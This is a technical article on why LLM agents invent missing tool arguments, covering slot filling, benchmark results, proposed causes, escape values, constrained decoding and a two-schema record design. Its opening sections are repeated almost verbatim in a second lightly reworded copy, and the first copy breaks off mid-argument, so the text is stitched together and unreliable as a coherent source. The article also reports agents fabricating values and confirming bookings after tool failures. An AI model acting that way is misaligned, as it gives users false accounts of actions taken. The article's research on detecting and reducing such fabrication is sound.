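# Clarification questions and slot filling as a way to reduce hallucinated tool arguments in LLM agents

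## Why agents invent missing values, and where slot filling comes from

A large language model (LLM) is a program that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. An LLM agent is an LLM running inside software that lets it use tools to take actions, such as looking up an order, sending an email, or booking a courier. A tool is a function in ordinary program code, often a web service with an API (application programming interface). The developer describes the tool to the model in a schema, a machine-readable list of the tool's fields that gives each field's type, its allowed values, and whether it is required or optional. A call is invalid if it omits a required field.

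*When2Call* (Ross, Mahabaleshwarkar and Suhara, 2025) describes how a tool call usually works. The developer puts the schemas into the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before the user's first message. When a tool seems useful, the model writes a tool call, usually in JSON, a plain-text format for structured data. The call contains the function's name and the arguments, which are the values for the fields the model fills. The surrounding software intercepts the call, runs it and returns the result to the model, which then replies to the user.

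Users often leave out a value the tool needs. The agent can then ask for it, look it up, or make it up. An argument is hallucinated if no user statement, lookup, sound inference or declared default supports it. This is true even if the value turns out to be right, because the agent had no way of knowing that. Slot filling, a practice older than LLMs, is the alternative. The agent keeps the needed values in a record whose fields can stay empty, and acts only when the record is complete.

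### A parcel pickup

Take a courier company's tool, `book_pickup(address, date, time_window, parcel_count)`. All four fields are required, and `time_window` accepts morning, afternoon or evening. A customer whose account holds two addresses writes "Collect my parcels on Friday". An agent could respond at once with this call:

```json
{
  "name": "book_pickup",
  "arguments": {
    "address": "14 Mill Lane",
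    "date": "2026-12-11",
    "time_window": "morning",
    "parcel_count": 2
  }
}
```

The call passes every schema check, but only the date is supported, since it follows from "Friday" and today's date. Mill Lane is one of the customer's two addresses, and nothing indicates which one they meant. Nobody mentioned the morning. The plural "parcels" means there is more than one, but not how many. The booking goes through without an error message, so the customer may not learn of the problem until the courier arrives at the wrong house.

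Here is the same request as a record with unfilled fields.

| Field | Value | Source tag |
|---|---|---|
| address | unfilled (two candidates on the account) | none |
| date | 2026-12-11 | inference from "Friday" |
| time_window | unfilled | none |
| parcel_count | unfilled | none |

A controller (program code outside the model) reads the record, finds three unfilled fields and holds back the call. The agent asks the customer which address they mean, what part of the day suits them and how many parcels there are. The answers go into the record, each tagged with its source. The controller then runs the call.

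### Neighbouring failures

Several other things can go wrong with the same request, and they need different remedies.

| Failure | In the pickup example | How to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Malformed call | `time_window` is "noon", or the address is absent | Check the call against the schema |
| Wrong tool | The agent calls a parcel-tracking tool | Compare the tool's purpose with the request |
| Misread value | The user said Friday, the call has Thursday's date | Compare the argument with the conversation |
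| Hallucinated argument | `time_window` is "morning" and nobody mentioned a time | Look for any source at all for the value |
| Fabricated result | The booking system times out and the agent reports a confirmed pickup | Compare the reply with the tool's output |

*Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) studies the last row by having models call a tool, giving them an unusable response, and checking whether they state a value anyway. Any value the model invents there comes after the call, whereas a hallucinated argument is invented before it, and the tool may work perfectly.

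Researchers draw these distinctions differently. *LLM-based Frameworks for API Argument Filling in Task-Oriented Conversational Systems* (Mok, Kachuee and colleagues, 2024) splits the work into choosing the API, filling its arguments and writing the response, which at least separates a wrong tool from a wrong argument. Ross and colleagues count invented tools, invented parameters and invented answers separately. *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations*, a survey by Lin, Ning and colleagues (2025), sorts agent hallucinations by the stage at which they arise: reasoning, execution, perception, memorization or communication. An invented parcel count doesn't fit neatly into one stage, because the survey lists incomplete goals as a cause under reasoning, but the error occurs in execution, when the agent turns its plan into a call.

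The most detailed taxonomy of argument failures comes from Xiong, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Butterfly Effects in Toolchains*, who read through the calls of ToolLLaMA, a model built for tool use, and arrived at five categories:

- missing information: the call lacks parameters the task needs;
- redundant information: the call sets extra parameters that the user never mentioned;
- hallucinated name: the call contains a parameter that the tool does not have;
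- task deviation: a value departs from what the task requires, such as a wrong region, time or ID;
- specification mismatch: a value has the wrong type, range or format.

No single category here matches the hallucinated argument. Most cases fall under task deviation, but so do misread values, and an extra parameter with an invented value falls under redundant information. The scoring also misses guesses that happen to be right, because Xiong and colleagues compare each call with a known correct one.

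### How often requests leave something out

In *Learning to Ask*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2024) studied what is wrong with unclear requests before building NoisyToolBench, a benchmark that tests agents on them. They took 100 APIs from an existing collection, covering 49 subject areas from sports to finance, and recruited ten volunteers with a bachelor's degree, good English and some experience of LLMs. Each volunteer wrote one request per API, for a total of 1,000. The researchers picked out the problematic requests by hand and sorted them.

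| Problem | Example | Share of problematic requests |
|---|---|---|
| Missing key information | "Set an alarm to wake me up", with no time | 56.0% |
| Errors in the request | A mistyped account name or password | 17.3% |
| Beyond the tools' capabilities | No available API can do what the user wants | 15.3% |
| Multiple references | The director of "The Matrix", when several versions exist | 11.3% |

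The 56.0% figure is the share of problematic requests that lacked key information, not the share of all thousand requests. Wang and colleagues call the requests real-world, which overstates it, since volunteers wrote them for the study with the API in front of them. Someone who can see the fields is probably less likely to forget one than an ordinary user is, but someone writing a hundred requests in a row may get careless, so it's hard to say whether the figure is too high or too low. It seems to be fair evidence that omission is the most common fault, but it is a weak estimate of how often customers omit things.

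In the pickup request, the time window is missing and the address is ambiguous. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AM-Bench*, rewrote 48 computer tasks so that the goal, the context or the constraints were either ambiguous or missing. They ran five models in four harnesses (the software that manages a model's context and tools), for a total of 20,160 runs. Missing information lowered success more than ambiguous information did, whether it concerned the goal, the context or the constraints. Some of the drop came from agents that sensibly stopped to ask a question, because they got no reply and their tasks were counted as unfinished. The tasks were also long workflows, which can fail in many ways besides an invented argument.

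Xiong and colleagues tested more directly what models do when a value is missing. They took 600 runs for each of four models, deleted either the first or the last parameter value from the user's request, and ran the models again. Task deviation appeared in 42% to 59% of runs, depending on the model and on which value was deleted, compared with 4% to 21% when they instead added distracting information to the request. Calls with missing information stayed at roughly 3% to 10% after the deletion. So the models mostly filled in a value instead of leaving it out. The models are old (they include GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4o-mini), and the conversations had a single turn, so there was no later user reply to draw on.

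Some deletions did no harm. When a request lost the "ja" from "Japanese language (ja)", the model could still infer the code. In other cases, it called a second tool to find the missing value. Neither is a hallucinated argument by the definition above, because inference and lookup are legitimate sources.

Newer models still rarely ask questions. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tests agents that operate a computer for simulated users with different personalities. The users left out requirements mostly on tasks that involved finding information, and on those tasks only GPT-6 Astra (23.0%) and Claude Opus 5.5 (11.8%) asked a question in more than 5% of cases. Of the 609 questions that all the models asked across the benchmark, 24% were about something the user had omitted and 53% were about something the user had already stated.

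### Proposed causes

Wang and colleagues attribute invented values to next-token training. A model learns to continue text plausibly, and the plausible continuation of `"time_window":` is a time window. They present this as a finding but ran no experiment to test it, and there is some reason to doubt that next-token training is a sufficient explanation.

One reason to doubt that next-token prediction fully explains invented values is that models of this kind all start from it, yet differ widely in how often they invent values. In *SilentProbe*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave twelve models a commercial search tool with twenty parameters. Some of the values cannot be guessed, such as the pagination cursor, a code that the server issues to mark the next page of results. Two models filled an unguessable parameter in every call, 58 of 58 and 67 of 67, while five others never did, in 72 calls.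 One model put an asterisk in every visible field, a wildcard syntax that the schema doesn't mention. The researchers work for Monid, the company whose gateway carried the calls, though it's hard to see how that would bias this particular count.

The other reason is theoretical. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, derive errors from the statistics of fitting a model to a body of text, and their analysis does not depend on predicting one word at a time. They turn the model into a classifier that judges whether a statement is valid, by checking whether the model gives it a probability above a threshold. If that classifier errs at the rate err<sub>iiv</sub> ("is it valid"), then the rate at which the model generates errors satisfies

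$$\mathrm{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}} - \frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|} - \delta ,$$

where $|\mathcal{V}|$ and $|\mathcal{E}|$ are the numbers of valid and erroneous plausible statements, and $\delta$ measures miscalibration, which the authors argue is small after the first stage of training. Where the data has no pattern to learn, as with strangers' birthdays, the classifier does badly and the bound is high.

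How much of this carries over to arguments? The bound, I think one has to say, only loosely.

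## Why agents invent missing values, and where slot filling comes from

A large language model (LLM) is a program that produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. An LLM agent is an LLM running inside software that lets it act by calling tools, for example to look up an order, send an email, or book a courier. A tool is a function in ordinary code, often a web service with an API (application programming interface). The developer describes each tool to the model in a schema, a machine-readable list of the tool's fields that gives each field's type, the values it allows, and whether it is required. A call that omits a required field is invalid.

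*When2Call* (Ross, Mahabaleshwarkar and Suhara, 2025) describes the usual sequence for a tool call. The developer puts the tool schemas in the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before the user's first message. When a tool seems useful, the model writes a call, usually in JSON, a plain-text format for structured data. The call contains the function's name and its arguments, which are the values for the fields the model fills in. The surrounding software intercepts the call, runs it and returns the result, and the model then replies to the user.

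Users often leave out a value that a tool requires. The agent can then ask for it, look it up, or make it up. An argument is hallucinated if no user statement, lookup, sound inference or declared default supports it, even if it turns out to be right, since the agent had no way of knowing. Slot filling, a practice older than LLMs, is the alternative to making values up. The agent keeps the required values in a record whose fields can stay empty, and acts only when the record is complete.

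### A parcel pickup

Take a courier company's tool, `book_pickup(address, date, time_window, parcel_count)`. All four fields are required, and `time_window` accepts morning, afternoon or evening. A customer whose account holds two addresses writes "Collect my parcels on Friday". An agent could respond at once with this call:

```json
{
  "name": "book_pickup",
  "arguments": {
    "address": "14 Mill Lane",
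    "date": "2026-12-11",
    "time_window": "morning",
    "parcel_count": 2
  }
}
```

The call passes every check against the schema, but only the date has any support, since it follows from "Friday" and today's date. Mill Lane is one of the customer's two addresses, and nothing indicates which one to use. Nobody mentioned the morning, and "parcels" means only that there is more than one. The booking goes through without an error message, and the customer may learn of the problem when the courier arrives at the wrong house.

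Here is the same request as a record with unfilled fields.

| Field | Value | Source tag |
|---|---|---|
| address | unfilled (two candidates on the account) | none |
| date | 2026-12-11 | inference from "Friday" |
| time_window | unfilled | none |
| parcel_count | unfilled | none |

A controller (program code outside the model) reads the record, finds three unfilled fields and holds the call. The agent asks which address the customer means, what time of day suits them and how many parcels there are. The answers go into the record, each tagged with its source, and then the controller runs the call.

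### Neighbouring failures

Several other things can go wrong with the same request, and they need different remedies.

| Failure | In the pickup example | How to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Malformed call | `time_window` is "noon", or the address is absent | Check the call against the schema |
| Wrong tool | The agent calls a parcel-tracking tool | Compare the tool's purpose with the request |
| Misread value | The user said Friday, the call has Thursday's date | Compare the argument with the conversation |
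| Hallucinated argument | `time_window` is "morning" and nobody mentioned a time | Look for any source at all for the value |
| Fabricated result | The booking system times out and the agent reports a confirmed pickup | Compare the reply with the tool's output |

*Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) covers the last row. It tests whether a model that must call a tool and gets an unusable response will state a value anyway. A hallucinated argument differs because the model invents it before the call, and the tool itself may work perfectly.

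Researchers draw these boundaries differently. *LLM-based Frameworks for API Argument Filling in Task-Oriented Conversational Systems* (Mok, Kachuee and colleagues, 2024) splits the work into choosing the API, filling its arguments and writing the response, which at least separates a wrong tool from a wrong argument. Ross and colleagues distinguish invented tools, invented parameters and invented answers. The survey *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (Lin, Ning and colleagues, 2025) sorts agent hallucinations by the stage at which they arise: reasoning, execution, perception, memorization or communication. An invented parcel count fits this scheme awkwardly, because the survey lists incomplete goals as a cause under reasoning, but the error occurs in execution, when the agent turns its plan into a call.

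The taxonomy closest to the present subject comes from Xiong, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Butterfly Effects in Toolchains*, who read through the calls of ToolLLaMA, a model built for tool use, and arrived at five categories:

- missing information: the call lacks parameters the task needs;
- redundant information: the call sets extra parameters that the user never mentioned;
- hallucinated name: the call contains a parameter that the tool does not have;
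- task deviation: a value departs from what the task requires, such as a wrong region, time or ID;
- specification mismatch: a value has the wrong type, range or format.

No single category here matches hallucinated arguments. "Task deviation" covers most cases, but it also covers misread values, and an extra parameter with an invented value falls under "redundant information". Xiong and colleagues also score each call by comparing it with a known correct one, so an invented value that happens to be correct goes undetected.

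### How often requests leave something out

In *Learning to Ask*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2024) studied what is wrong with unclear requests before building NoisyToolBench, a benchmark that tests agents on such requests. They took 100 APIs from an existing collection, covering 49 subject areas from sports to finance, and recruited ten volunteers with a bachelor's degree, good English and some experience of LLMs. Each volunteer wrote one request per API, for a total of 1,000. The researchers then picked out the problematic requests by hand and sorted them.

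| Problem | Example | Share of problematic requests |
|---|---|---|
| Missing key information | "Set an alarm to wake me up", with no time | 56.0% |
| Errors in the request | A mistyped account name or password | 17.3% |
| Beyond the tools' capabilities | No available API can do what the user wants | 15.3% |
| Multiple references | The director of "The Matrix", when several versions exist | 11.3% |

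The 56.0% is a share of the problematic requests, and it doesn't show how many of the thousand were problematic. Wang and colleagues overstate things by calling the material real-world, since volunteers wrote the requests for the study with the API in front of them. Someone who can see the fields is probably less likely to forget one than an ordinary user, but someone writing a hundred requests in a row may get careless, so it's hard to tell whether the figure is too high or too low. It seems to be reasonable evidence that omission is the most common fault, but it is a weak estimate of how often customers omit things.

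In the pickup request, the time window is missing and the address is ambiguous because it could refer to more than one place. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared these two kinds of gap by rewriting 48 computer tasks so that the goal, context or constraints were either ambiguous or missing. It tested five models in four harnesses (the software that manages a model's context and tools), for a total of 20,160 runs. Missing information lowered success more than ambiguous information did, whether the gap was in the goal, context or constraints. Some of the drop came from agents that sensibly stopped to ask a question, because they got no reply and their runs counted as unfinished. The tasks were also long workflows, in which agents can fail in many ways besides inventing an argument.

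Xiong and colleagues tested more directly how models handle a missing value. They took 600 runs for each of four models, deleted either the first or the last parameter value from the user's request, and ran the models again. Task deviation appeared in 42% to 59% of runs, depending on the model and which value was deleted, compared with 4% to 21% when they added distracting information to the request instead. Calls with missing information stayed at roughly 3% to 10% after the deletion, so the models usually supplied some value rather than leaving it out. The models are old (they include GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4o-mini), and the conversations had a single turn, so there was no later user message to draw on.

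Some deletions did not make the agent fail. For example, a request that mentioned "Japanese language (ja)" kept its meaning when "ja" was removed. In other cases, the model called a second tool to find the missing value. Neither value is a hallucinated argument by the definition above, because an agent can legitimately infer a value or look it up.

Newer models still seldom ask clarifying questions. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tests agents that operate a computer for simulated users with different personas. The users left out requirements mostly on tasks that involved finding information, and on those tasks only GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 asked a question in more than 5% of cases (23.0% and 11.8%). Across the whole benchmark, the models asked 609 questions, of which 24% were about something the user had omitted and 53% were about something the user had already stated.

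### Proposed causes

Wang and colleagues attribute invented values to next-token training. A model learns to continue text plausibly, so after `"time_window":` it writes a time window, even if the user never gave one. They present this as a finding but ran no experiment to test it, and there is some reason to doubt that it fully explains the problem.

Models differ widely in how often they invent missing values. *SilentProbe* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gave twelve models a commercial search tool with twenty parameters. The models had no way to know some of the values, such as the pagination cursor, a code that the server issues to mark the next page of results. Two models filled an unguessable parameter in every call, 58 of 58 and 67 of 67. Five others never did, in 72 calls. One model put an asterisk in every field it could see, a wildcard syntax that the schema doesn't mention. (Li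 and colleagues work for Monid, the company whose gateway carried the calls, though it's hard to see how that would bias this count.) Next-token prediction is the common starting point for models of this kind, so it alone is unlikely to explain a split of 100% against 0%.

There is also a theoretical reason. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, derive errors from the statistics of fitting a model to a body of text, and their analysis does not depend on predicting one word at a time. They turn the model into a classifier that judges whether a statement is valid, by checking whether the model gives it a probability above a threshold. Call that classifier's error rate $\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}$, for "is it valid". The rate at which the model generates errors then satisfies

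$$\mathrm{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}} - \frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|} - \delta ,$$

where $|\mathcal{V}|$ and $|\mathcal{E}|$ are the numbers of valid and erroneous plausible statements, and $\delta$ measures miscalibration, which they argue is small after the first stage of training. Where the data has no pattern to learn, as with strangers' birthdays, the classifier does badly and the bound is high.

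Probably only part of this carries over to tool arguments. The bound concerns facts that the training text could have contained, but no corpus contains the number of parcels in one customer's hallway. The right output in that case is a question, which a model can learn to produce. The argument about grading fits better. Kalai and colleagues point out that most tests award a point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know", so a guess never lowers the score. Suppose the address and the time window were the only gaps in the pickup request, with every combination equally likely. A guess would be right one time in six, while a question would score zero in a test with nobody there to answer it. This doesn't establish how many of the invented values in real tool calls come from that incentive.

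A second proposed cause is training data in which users always supply all the information a call needs. Ross and colleagues tested this idea after noticing that public datasets for tool calling contain many examples of calls and few or none of follow-up questions. They built new examples by taking a request, choosing one required parameter, rewriting the request without it, and making a follow-up question the correct response. In other examples, no suitable tool was available and the correct response was to say so. A model with 4 billion parameters, trained on ordinary tool-calling data, scored 29.7 on their benchmark, where 100 would mean always choosing the right kind of response. It scored 48.1 when its training included the new examples, and 51.0 with a method that also showed it a wrong response to each request. However, its accuracy on ordinary complete requests fell from 57.9% to 51.7%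 with the first method and 54.0% with the second. The results show that the mix of training examples matters, but the benchmark covers several behaviours, so the gain doesn't measure invented arguments alone.

The experiment leaves unclear whether a model needs to see incomplete requests or to see *asking* as the right response to them. A result by Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Every User Says It All*, suggests the latter. They trained agents by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behavior earns reward over many attempts at a task. The simulated customers stated everything, but in some versions a marker reading "inaudible" replaced a share of their sentences. On a retail customer-service benchmark with 40% of sentences masked, a 4-billion-parameter agent trained on intact conversations completed 41.2% of tasks, while one trained under the same masking completed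 39.2%. Across both benchmarks and both model sizes, training with masked sentences never helped beyond noise. The comparison isn't exact, because these customers had given the details before they were masked, and because the score measures task success. But it counts against the idea that exposure to incomplete conversations is enough. *Ask, Condition or Abstain* (2026) provides similar evidence from logic problems without tools, where rewarding models for asking or abstaining when a problem lacked a premise improved their behavior.

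The third proposed cause is pressure to complete the task, for which the evidence is mostly indirect. *STaR-GATE* (2024) observes that preference training, which tunes a model towards replies that people rate highly, works on single replies and so favours an immediate answer. It cites an earlier finding that such training is correlated with fewer follow-up questions. Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025) ran a controlled experiment in *The Reasoning Trap*. They asked a 7-billion-parameter model for things that need a tool, such as the current time in a named village, but gave it no tool. The model made one up, or otherwise pretended, in 34.8% of cases. The rate rose to 90.2% after reinforcement learning on tool use with a written reasoning step before each call, and to 41.4% with the same data and reward but no reasoning step. Training on school mathematics, which involved no tools, also raised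 the rate. So some training for success does make a model less likely to stop. However, the experiment measures invented or irrelevant tools, so the 90.2% is not a rate of invented arguments. The form can also add pressure by marking fields as required, an effect that *PhantomFill* (2026) examines in thirteen models.

### From frames to function calls

Slot filling, in which a program uses a form to drive a conversation, is about fifty years old. In 1977 Daniel Bobrow and colleagues at Xerox described GUS, a program that acted as a travel agent for simple return flights in California. GUS kept a frame for the trip, with slots for details such as the destination and travel date. A slot could carry a small procedure for obtaining its value, either by computing it or by asking the client. The program worked through the frame, asking about empty slots and accepting details that the client volunteered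 early.

Telephone systems made it routine to ask for missing values in a loop. In VoiceXML, a language for voice applications that the World Wide Web Consortium standardised in 2004, the developer writes a form with fields and a prompt for each. A fixed algorithm finds the first empty field, plays its prompt, stores the caller's answer and repeats until the form is complete. The loop ran entirely in program code, so the system could mishear a caller but had no means of inventing a missing value such as a departure city.

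Research on dialogue state tracking concentrated on recording slot values. People change their minds and mention several things at once, so the tracker re-estimates every slot after each turn. In *An Approach to Build Zero-Shot Slot-Filling System for Industry-Grade Conversational Assistants*, Bhargav, Neelam and colleagues (2024) define the task much like tool calling. The slots are the parameters of an API, and the tracker uses the conversation so far and a description of each slot to assign each one a value. Every value starts as "none" and changes only as the user reveals something. They fine-tuned LLMs for this task, then processed the output so that a free-text value had to be a literal piece of the conversation and a categorical value had to come from a permitted list. The first rule blocks a made-up street name, but the second would allow "morning" if it were on the list, even when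 nothing in the conversation supported it. The tracker could leave a slot empty, but another component of the system had to ask the user for the missing value.

OpenAI added function calling to its API in 2023, and other companies soon offered it too. The schema's required fields are recognisably the slots of a frame, but the mechanism no longer includes a separate loop to manage them. One model now reads the conversation, fills the fields and decides whether to ask, all in the same generated text, and a developer who wants a stored record or a controller has to build it. Some did so almost immediately. In *Reverse Chain* (2023), the LLM completes each argument by taking the value from the request or its context, getting it from another API, or returning "None", in which case a fixed rule triggers a question to the user.

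## Designing the record so that a field can stay empty

*Reverse Chain* can return "None" for an argument because its format allows that answer, but most tool schemas don't. `book_pickup` accepts only morning, afternoon or evening, so a model calling it has to pick one of the three even if the customer never mentioned a time. There is decent evidence that the lack of an empty option can by itself cause models to make up values, though the effect varies a lot between models.

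### One question in three formats

*PhantomFill*, published by Rana Muhammad Usman in July 2026, tested thirteen models on unanswerable questions, varying only the reply format. In the main test, each model received a social-media post with its engagement counts (such as 12,400 likes and 870 replies) but not the text of the replies, and had to describe how people were reacting. The input didn't contain enough information to tell, so any definite answer was made up.

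The replies came in three formats:

- free text, two to four sentences long;
- JSON with an escape value, an allowed entry that completes a field without inventing anything (here `insufficient_evidence` in fields with a fixed list of values, and null in text and list fields);
- JSON with required fields and no escape value: a sentiment from a fixed list, a minimum number of themes, and a representative reaction.

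Each model had 40 trials per format, except Opus, which had 53 in each JSON format. The table shows the share of trials in which the model invented a reaction.

| Model | Free text | JSON with escape value | JSON with required fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 58% | 0% |
| Nine open-weight models | 65–100% | 60–100% | 100% |

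GPT-5.5 shows the effect of the format most clearly. It said in free text that it had no basis for an answer, chose the escape value whenever one was available, and invented a public mood every time it had neither free text nor an escape value. With 40 trials, the true rate behind the 2% could be as high as 13%, and the one behind the 100% as low as 91%, which still leaves a gap of 78 percentage points.

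The results support a weaker claim for the open-weight models. Eight of the nine already invented a reaction in at least 82% of free-text trials, so required fields could not raise the rate much. Only Gemma 4 e4B showed a large increase, from 65% in free text to 100% with required fields. Gemma 4 26B invented a reaction in 88% of free-text trials but 60% of trials with the escape value, so Usman's statement that all nine models ignored the escape value is slightly too strong.

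Among the Claude models, refusal didn't consistently rise or fall with size. Haiku, the smallest, refused the required form in all 40 trials and explained in prose why it couldn't complete it honestly. Sonnet filled in the form 90% of the time and did no better when it offered an escape value. Opus refused in 39 of 53 trials. Usman infers that resistance comes from training, not scale. That seems right, but nobody outside Anthropic can tell from three models which part of the training is responsible.

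If a model refuses by writing a paragraph, software that expects JSON may crash. GPT-5.5 with the escape value was the only combination in the experiment that produced no invented values and no broken output.

These were single-turn extraction tasks with no user to ask and nowhere to look anything up, so the 100% is not an estimate of how often GPT-5.5 would invent arguments in a conversation. At the start of a turn, an agent can usually reply in ordinary text instead of calling a tool, which makes its situation closer to the free-text format. The experiment does show that a model can invent values once it has started filling in a form that doesn't allow empty fields. The inputs were also synthetic and in English, and all four commercial models now have successors.

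### Which fields models invent, and what an instruction can do

Usman ran a second test with 20 customer-support tickets whose message body read "call audio not transcribed". GPT-5.5 again invented nothing in free text or with the escape value, but it invented something in every trial with required fields. It invented far more for some fields than for others.

| Required field | Kind of field | Invented by GPT-5.5 |
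|---|---|---|
| Customer's sentiment | One value from a fixed list | 20 of 20 |
| Main complaints | List with a minimum length | 3 of 20 |
| Representative quote | Free text | 0 of 20 |

The model wrote "no quote available" in the quote field. According to the paper's abstract, GPT-5.5 quoted customers it never heard, but these counts contradict that. Usman's explanation, that a text field has room for a disclaimer and a fixed list doesn't, fits the numbers well.

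By that reasoning, `time_window` is the field most at risk in the pickup form. `parcel_count` has the same weakness, since a whole number can't include a disclaimer either, though the experiment had no number fields. The address is a text field, so a model could write "not provided" there. This would be honest, but it would also pass the schema check, and unless some code recognised the disclaimer, the courier's system would have a booking at an address called "not provided".

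None of the Claude models invented anything about the silent customers. Haiku and Sonnet refused in prose, and Opus returned a small JSON object of its own with the status "insufficient_data" and a reason. All four commercial models filled in every field correctly when the ticket included the transcript, so they weren't refusing everything. Sonnet's invention rate was 90% for the crowd and zero for the customers, even though both tasks used the same kind of form. A developer therefore can't safely assume that a rate from one kind of task will hold for another, and has to test the actual form.

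In Usman's test, telling the model not to guess was a poor safeguard on its own when fields were required. The system instruction forbade inferring sentiment and required the model to state when it had no reaction data. In an earlier free-text version of the task, it cut inventions from 39% to 4%. With required fields, it made no difference for GPT-5.5, Llama 3.1 8B or either Gemma model, and Opus did well with or without it. Phi-4's invention rate fell from 100% to 0% because it returned null everywhere, which it could do only because nothing enforced the schema. Each model had only ten trials, so the test could have missed a modest effect.

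### Constrained decoding

In those tests the schema was text in the prompt, so a model could ignore it. Many production systems prevent this with constrained decoding, which allows only tokens that the schema permits at each step.

Geng, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *JSONSchemaBench*, set out the procedure as a loop. The software reads the output so far and works out which tokens could legally come next. It builds a mask with a 1 for each legal token and a 0 for every other token. The model scores all the tokens as usual, the mask removes the illegal ones, and the sampler picks from the rest. The loop repeats until the output is complete. If the model gives token $t$ the probability $p(t)$ and the mask gives it $m(t)$, ordinary sampling then uses

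$$p'(t) = \frac{m(t)\,p(t)}{\sum_u m(u)\,p(u)} .$$

Suppose the model has reached the value of `time_window`, and treat each possible value as one token. The probabilities below are made up.

| Next value | Model's own probability | Three times of day allowed | Null allowed as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| unknown | 0.60 | 0 | 0 |
| null | 0.10 | 0 | 0.25 |
| morning | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.375 |
| afternoon | 0.09 | 0.30 | 0.225 |
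| evening | 0.06 | 0.20 | 0.15 |

The model puts most of its probability on "unknown", but the mask excludes that value, so the model must pick one of three times of day, and its choice looks confident. Allowing null helps only in proportion to the probability the model gives to null itself, so the model can still pick "morning" when null is allowed.

Something like this probably explains why an escape value did not help when Usman reran the social-media test under constrained decoding with five open-weight models of 3 to 14 billion parameters. The models invented a reaction in 98% to 100% of trials without an escape value and in 100% with one. Across 203 trials, they never used the escape value on the sentiment, the themes or the representative reaction, the three fields that decide whether an answer counts as invented, though they used it twelve times on a fourth field, the level of controversy.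 (Five models with 40 trials each make 200, so the other three trials must have come from elsewhere, perhaps from a sixth model that Usman set aside because most of its output was empty.)

Usman interprets the results as showing that the models declined to use the escape value wherever it would have meant giving up an answer. Twelve cases, nine from Qwen 2.5 7B and three from Llama 3.1 8B, seem too few to support that. The other three models never used it. The simpler reading is that the models could use the escape value but were unlikely to generate it. Gemma 4 26B, the open-weight model that had sometimes used it earlier, wasn't in this test because Usman lacked the hardware.

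Geng and colleagues found that constrained decoding slightly improved accuracy on ordinary tasks, by up to 4%. But it guarantees only the form of the output. Anthropic's Claude documentation page *Strict tool use* gives the example of a booking tool with a `passengers` field. Strict mode ensures that the field contains the number 2 instead of the word "two", but it would also accept a 2 that nobody had asked for.

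### A second test of the escape value

Escape values look better in a preregistered study, *Padding to k* (Barali and Paudel, 2026). Barali and Paudel asked eight open-weight models to list items from real documents, such as the requests in an email, under schemas that required a minimum number of items. Some documents held fewer items than the required three or five, and others held none when the schema required at least one.

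| Schema | Too few items: lists longer than the true count | No items: lists with at least one entry |
|---|---|---|
| No minimum | 34.5% | 34.9% |
| Minimum shown in the prompt | 55.4% | 42.3% |
| Minimum enforced by the decoder | 90.1% | 82.4% |
| Minimum enforced, "N/A" allowed | 51.0% | 30.0% |

The decoder made the 90.1% almost inevitable. In the last row, allowing "N/A" removed a large share of the padding, and on empty documents it brought the rate below that of a schema with no minimum. So open-weight models can use an escape value under constrained decoding. The difference from *PhantomFill* may come from model size, since this study included models with up to 32 billion parameters. The two smallest models, Qwen3.5 0.8B and 2B, appear in both studies, and here they still padded 89.6% and 83.0% of their lists. The prompt also included an instruction to write "N/A" if the information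 wasn't available, which may have helped.

Libraries that validate JSON often send an invalid reply back to the model with the error message. In the same study, Barali and Paudel did this with lists shorter than the minimum. The share of lists with too many entries rose from 10.0% to 69.0% with Qwen3.5-9B and from 14.0% to 78.3% with Kimi K3. An error such as "parcel_count is required" would plausibly have a similar effect, though none of these studies tested that. It seems safer to send that kind of error to the controller, which can ask the customer.

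Qwen3.5-9B padded more with reasoning switched on, and in 88% to 89% of its padded outputs, the shortage of items had already come up in the reasoning.

### Two schemas for one call

The courier's system can't book a pickup without a time window, but the model must be able to leave that field empty when it doesn't know the time. One solution is to use two schemas. The model fills in a working record that can have gaps, and when the record is complete, the controller copies the values into a final call that doesn't allow empty fields. The model never writes the final call, so it never has to invent a value to complete it.

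The experiments above tested the escape value, but none tested this whole arrangement in an agent. The escape value worked for GPT-5.5, mostly for Opus, partly for the larger open-weight models, and hardly at all for the smallest. The separation into two schemas is an inference from those results.

Here is the working record after "Collect my parcels on Friday".

```json
{
  "address": {
    "state": "unfilled",
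    "value": null,
    "source": null,
    "candidates": ["14 Mill Lane", "3 Station Road"]
  },
  "date": {
    "state": "filled",
    "value": "2026-12-11",
    "source": "inference",
    "evidence": "on Friday"
  },
  "time_window": { "state": "unfilled", "value": null, "source": null },
  "parcel_count": { "state": "unfilled", "value": null, "source": null }
}
```

The final schema has no gaps, no escape values and no notes about sources, because the courier's system has no use for them.

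```json
{
  "name": "book_pickup",
  "parameters": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "address": { "type": "string" },
      "date": { "type": "string", "format": "date" },
      "time_window": {
        "type": "string",
        "enum": ["morning", "afternoon", "evening"]
      },
      "parcel_count": { "type": "integer", "minimum": 1 }
    },
    "required": ["address", "date", "time_window", "parcel_count"],
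    "additionalProperties": false
  }
}
```

The model doesn't have to write the whole working record either. It can fill in a smaller form after each message, and the controller can update the record from that. This is what the form might contain for the time window:

```json
"time_window": {
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "evidence": {
      "type": "string",
      "description": "The customer's words about the time of day, or 'none'"
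    },
    "value": {
      "type": "string",
      "enum": ["morning", "afternoon", "evening", "not_stated", "declined"]
    }
  },
  "required": ["evidence", "value"],
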